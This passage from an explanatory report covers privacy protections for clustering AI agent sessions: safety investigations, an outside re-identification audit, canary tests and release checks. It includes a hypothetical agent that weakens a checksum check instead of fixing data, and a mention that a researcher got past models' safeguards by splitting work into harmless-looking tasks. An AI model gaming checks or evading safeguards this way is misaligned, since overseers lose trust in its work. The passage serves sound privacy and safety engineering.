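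Tucker-Ray and colleagues cite two other private methods from 2026, by Cohen et al. and Chen et al. It is unclear whether either protects all of a user's or organisation's conversations as a unit, so a provider should examine both before designing its own method.

### What the same protections hide from safety teams

Suppose that when a checksum fails, Larkmoor's agent sometimes weakens the check instead of correcting the data, and then releases the software. A badly worded rule in the company's instructions file causes this in 80 sessions, all at Larkmoor. Requiring each published cluster to include at least 20 organisations would hide this dangerous fault from anyone who relied on the published clusters. Capping Larkmoor's sessions or describing them more vaguely would probably hide it too.

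Deliberate misuse can be just as concentrated, and counting linked accounts as one user makes it harder to see. If a provider counted the spam network that Clio found this way, the cluster that exposed the network would fall below a minimum number of users, and the provider would withhold it.

Anthropic deals with this by using different rules for safety investigations. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs have no minimum cluster size and no privacy auditor, and that staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people can see the results. These runs also cover some business traffic from Anthropic's API, though the published examples come only from consumers.

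Besides the spam network, Clio found many accounts using the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Investigators concluded that these accounts were coordinated. Clio also found heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. A minimum of 50 accounts per cluster would probably have hidden the resellers. In each case, designated staff investigated before Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

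Safety runs can also reveal mistakes in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues compared a model's ratings of how concerning conversations were with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and some harmless security-related programming questions. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

Even without a minimum, clustering only finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If Larkmoor's agent had weakened the check only once, the session would probably have gone unnoticed in a cluster of ordinary debugging. A provider therefore needs other ways to monitor individual sessions.

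### Keeping research and safety separate

Separate rules for research and safety make sense because researchers rarely need to know which company has a problem, but investigators can't fix it without knowing. If investigators have their own access, the provider can set strict rules for publication without making misuse harder to find.

The disadvantage is that customers have to trust a part of the system that outsiders can't see. On its help page, Anthropic says research with Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations or "customer-specific data", but this doesn't apply to safety investigations. A provider should record who opens which sessions and why, and let an independent auditor check those records. It should also prevent staff from using safety results for other purposes, such as sales.

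Results from a research run can safely be shared with a safety team, but using safety results for research is riskier. When a research run reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety team as standard practice. These results can't replace a safety run, because the research run has already dropped the small clusters. Before publishing anything from a safety run, the provider should apply all the rules for a public release.

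Anthropic excludes some customers from safety runs, including trusted organisations whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data. If Larkmoor had such an agreement, it would have to find the fault itself.

Faults at legitimate customers need a different response from misuse. The provider should tell Larkmoor about the weakened checks, since Larkmoor can correct the instruction and already knows the confidential details. Other companies might have similar instructions, so the public should learn about the problem too. The provider could reproduce the problem in an invented repository and publish that test without using any of Larkmoor's sessions.

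Published clusters will still understate problems that affect only a few organisations. To help readers allow for this, the provider could say how many clusters it withheld and what share of all sessions they contained, as long as nobody could use these totals to work out one company's figures. It can also publish individual cases of misuse separately, as Anthropic does in its threat reports. The September 2026 edition describes operations that Anthropic disrupted over the previous eight months.

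## Testing a set of clusters before release

A provider should have someone try to identify organisations in the finished clusters before it publishes them, whichever protections it chooses. The closest published example is the audit of Anthropic's 2026 pilot, although that covered only consumer data.

### The audit by Imperial College London

Anthropic gave the job to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which attacks privacy systems to find their weaknesses. According to the lab's news page (2025), its members had previously found that Google's privacy guarantees for aggregated data from 300 million Maps users were incorrect. They had also broken Diffix, a commercial product that adds noise to the answers analysts get from a database.

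The testers received Anthropic's threat model and the clusters it was about to publish from the three studies, which together covered about 750,000 conversations. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to re-identify users or violate the threat model in some other way.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes, so the $1,000 budget would have paid for at least 2,000 attempts. However, an interview about someone's research contains much more detail than a two-sentence cluster description.

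The testers didn't re-identify anyone or find a violation of the threat model. They linked only one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project, using distinctive details in the cluster's description.

Anthropic left the cluster in the release because identifying a widely shared tool isn't a harm under its threat model. The changes it plans in response include less distinctive descriptions, its own linking tests and a higher minimum number of users. It considers the higher minimum the most effective of these changes. It will also keep working with outside testers as the programme grows.

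As of December 2026, the testers don't appear to have published a report of their own. In its short account, Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part or how many wrong guesses they made. It also doesn't mention any test cases with known answers, so it is hard to judge how many identifiable clusters the testers may have missed. Other researchers can repeat the exercise, because Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to the released clusters on Hugging Face.

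Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attackers who plant conversations. They argue that outside researchers or their acquaintances could now do this using a study's design. Anthropic considered malicious researchers but didn't think they were a serious risk, because researchers never see conversations or run the system. Staff also review each study's design and try it on public chats first. These checks might catch a researcher who asks improper questions, but they wouldn't catch one who tells a friend which conversations to plant.

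Annamalai and colleagues believe audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than the most practical one. For business clusters, that would mean giving the testers some of what a supplier or former employee knows.

### What the result implies for business traffic

The audit included no business data, so its implications for companies have to be inferred. It showed that wording peculiar to one tool can survive summarising, clustering and human review. If a sample included Larkmoor's sessions, the wording of quayctl's error messages might also survive, and because quayctl is private, that wording would point to Larkmoor.

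A similar audit of business clusters might find nothing even if some of them identify an organisation. Testers can compare a description with an open-source project's public code and documentation, but quayctl has neither. Testers with only public sources could easily miss a cluster that a former employee would recognise immediately. A clean result from outsiders is therefore weaker evidence of safety for business clusters than for consumer ones.

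### Planting strings to see whether they leak

A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding invented details to the data and checking whether they appear in the summaries. In CanaryBench, Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted known strings, called canaries, at a rate of 60%. The canaries included invented email addresses, phone numbers and short unique phrases. Software then clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it.

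Mehta compared these summaries with a version that had two protections, a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and software that removed strings with recognisable patterns:

| | No protection | Minimum and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Published clusters | 54 | 32 |
| Published clusters with canaries in their conversations | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters whose summaries leaked a canary | 50 | 0 |

The 50 leaking clusters exposed only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, because each summary quoted very little. The leak rate was 2.8% per string but 96% per cluster. A provider that reported only the per-string rate would make its release look much safer than it was.

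Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, but redaction probably provided nearly all the protection. Without either, all but two of the 52 clusters with canaries leaked. If both runs formed the same clusters, at least 30 of the 32 that met the minimum would have leaked without redaction. The software had patterns for the canaries themselves, so its perfect score is little evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar name like quayctl.

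The minimum of 25 conversations per cluster removed 41% of the clusters, but these contained only about 7% of the canaries and probably a similar share of the conversations. The minimum applied to conversations, not users, so one person could have supplied all 25.

The 96% figure isn't an estimate of how often a system like Clio leaks, because Clio's model writes in its own words. But the test takes few enough resources to run before every release, and Mehta recommends not publishing summaries that leak a canary.

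### Why exact matching misses paraphrase

CanaryBench counts a leak only if the summary contains the exact planted string. The same check would find "quayctl" but not "Quay CTL" or "an in-house release tool". It also couldn't reliably detect mentions of Larkmoor's settlement freeze, because a model can describe the freeze in many ways.

Wen and Li measured how often text conveys facts indirectly. They had a model check their artificial interviews for the facts they had collected about each person. In the interviews, 30.8% of the facts appeared explicitly and another 21.6% indirectly. A search for only explicit mentions would have missed about 41% of the facts present. (The model that wrote the interviews had instructions to hint at direct identifiers, so the indirect share may be lower elsewhere.) Some of Li's matches also relied on descriptions that shared the publication's meaning but not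 its exact words.

A better test measures what a reader can work out. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests anonymisation tools by measuring which personal attributes a model can still infer from the cleaned text. Even the best tools it tested were far from perfect, especially when names appeared in unusual forms or indirect details were enough to identify someone.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind for organisations in clusters of agent sessions. The two tests below are proposals, and their results are invented.

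### Planting a whole company

Suppose a provider invents Vessenby Freight, a company that delivers frozen food. It has 80 developer accounts, so it can meet a minimum of 50 accounts by itself. Each account runs five agent sessions, for a total of 400. The company's repository is "vf-coldroute" and its release tool is "berthctl". Before each release, the new route planner runs alongside the old one for two nights, and then a depot manager signs it off.

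The provider should create the sessions by having agents do real tasks in a working copy of the invented repository. If a model wrote the 400 logs instead, they would probably be more alike than real sessions and cluster too easily. Some tasks should have nothing to do with releases. A few developers should use personal accounts, to test whether the provider counts those accounts as part of the company.

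The provider then adds the sessions to a copy of its sample and runs the whole pipeline. At each stage, a model marks whether the text states, implies or omits each detail, and a person checks a sample of its answers. The table counts details that the text states or implies:

| Stage | Texts | Company or repository name | Release tool | Two-night trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session logs | 400 | 400 | 320 | 240 |
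| Summaries | 400 | 2 | 24 | 200 |
| Cluster descriptions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After the privacy auditor | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After limits on each organisation's share | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the summarising model removed nearly all the names but kept the two-night trial in its summaries of most sessions that involved it. The privacy auditor then accepted every description. Only the limit on each organisation's share kept the trial out of the release. A provider that checked only the final output would find no leak and wouldn't notice that it was relying on a single safeguard. If the provider's records had listed Vessenby as several customers, the trial might have been released.

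One planted company counts as one trial, however many sessions it has, because its sessions all share the same names and procedures. The provider should plant perhaps 20 companies of different sizes in different industries. Even if none of them leaked, the true leak rate for companies like these could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The provider should publish clusters from a run without the planted sessions, because those sessions would distort the findings. Clusters differ from run to run, so the provider still needs to test the text it will publish.

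### Matching clusters to company profiles

To test the real clusters, the provider could choose 100 of them and, for each one, ask a tester to pick the organisation that supplied the most sessions from 50 company profiles. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. The other 49 companies should be in the same industry as that organisation, because otherwise the word "payments" alone might rule out most of them.

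The provider can prepare three versions of each profile. The first contains only public facts, the second adds what a supplier would know, and the third adds the internal tools and procedures that a former employee would remember. Comparing the results shows how much inside knowledge a tester needs to recognise a company. The profiles are confidential, so the provider needs the customers' permission to share them with an outside tester. Without it, the provider can use clusters from the planted companies instead.

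The tester should be free to give no answer, as a real reader would be. Suppose they answer for 12 of the 100 clusters and get nine right. They have identified only 9% of the clusters, but 75% of their answers are correct. Twelve random guesses would usually all be wrong. The provider should also include some clusters that match none of the 50 profiles, to see whether the tester recognises this.

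If the tester had to answer every time, guessing would produce about two correct matches in 100. The chance of getting six or more by luck would be less than 2%, so a score that high would be good evidence that the descriptions reveal something about the organisations.

When the tester is a model, the provider has to check how accurate it is at each confidence rating. In Wen and Li's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 44% of the time when it rated its confidence "high" and 97% when it rated it "very high". For six other set-ups, the gap in accuracy between the two ratings was only 7–22 percentage points. A confidence cut-off that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

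A model may also identify a company without naming it in its answer. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, accuracy at identifying people fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the person's name, the model had found the name during its search. The provider should therefore check the model's search logs as well as its answers. The provider also shouldn't count a refusal as protection, because Li got around models' safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks.

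Choosing from 50 profiles is easier than identifying a company from scratch, so the provider should also use a tester who has web search but no list. Most readers will be in that position.

### What a clean result proves

If a tester checks a random sample of clusters and identifies none, the true rate could still be above zero. Let p be the share of all clusters that this tester could identify. The chance of finding none in a sample of n independent clusters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

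p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clusters tested without a find | Highest consistent rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a tester cannot identify the organisation behind any of 600 clusters, the provider can say that the share of identifiable clusters is probably below 0.5%. A release of 10,000 clusters could still include up to 50 that the tester could identify.

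The calculation assumes that the clusters are independent. Suppose 30 of the 600 contain mostly Larkmoor's sessions and the tester knows nothing about payment companies. The tester will probably fail to recognise Larkmoor in any of them for the same reason, so the 30 clusters provide little more evidence than one would.

The result also applies only to that tester, with the same information and budget. To estimate what the tester misses, the provider can mix in descriptions of planted companies that someone with the full profile can recognise. If the tester identifies a share s of them, the limit for all recognisable clusters becomes roughly 3/(n × s). For example, if the tester identifies half of the planted companies, the limit for 600 clusters rises from 0.5% to 1%. This assumes the planted companies are about as hard to recognise as real ones.

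The formula doesn't apply directly to the Imperial audit, because the testers received all the clusters, not a random sample. The main uncertainty is how many identifiable clusters they missed. The testers showed that they could recognise at least one tool when they made the link to the open-source project, but one success isn't enough to estimate s.

### A release checklist

A provider could work through these steps before publishing clusters of business sessions:

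1. Choose whom to protect, set the minimums, and decide what counts as a failed test before looking at the results.
2. Run the planted companies through a copy of the pipeline and fix any stage that lets through too much.
3. Run the real sample without them, and apply the limits on accounts, organisations and each organisation's share.
4. Search every name and description, including those of parent categories, for customers' internal names and close variants.
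5. Give testers every cluster that only just met the limits, plus a random sample of the rest.
6. Check whether readers could combine the release with earlier ones to recover withheld figures.
7. Record the tests, the results and the reasons for publishing, and set a date to repeat the tests.

For personal data, the ICO requires organisations to document and justify a decision that data is anonymous, and to keep it under review as technology changes. The same practice makes sense for data about companies. Li warns that more interviews may become identifiable as the scientists publish further papers. Similarly, a Larkmoor engineer might describe the settlement freeze at a conference next year and make an old cluster recognisable. The provider could then remove the cluster from its website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

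### What to do with a cluster that fails

A cluster should fail if a tester correctly links it to an organisation and learns something that isn't public, which can include the fact that the organisation is a customer. The provider should find out which detail identified the organisation and which step should have removed it. Replacing a single revealing phrase with a more general description may be enough, but the provider should withhold a cluster that is mostly about one company's work.

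A new tester should check any revised description, because the first tester already knows the answer. The provider should also look for the same detail in neighbouring clusters and parent categories.

A failed test also suggests that some untested clusters are identifiable. If a tester identifies the organisation behind one cluster in a random sample of 600 from a release of 3,000, the best estimate is that they could do the same for about five clusters in the whole release, so removing the one they found would leave about four. The provider should therefore correct the step that failed, run the pipeline again and test a new sample.

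The provider shouldn't keep drawing samples until one turns up no identifiable clusters. If one cluster in 600 is identifiable and the provider changes nothing, a new sample of 600 still has a 37% chance of turning up none.

Anthropic gave its outside researchers a brief reason whenever it altered or removed a cluster. This is good practice, but with business data the reason could itself disclose confidential information. A former Larkmoor employee who read "Removed because it identifies a payment company's release tool" would learn much of what the provider was trying to hide. "Removed for confidentiality" would be safer.
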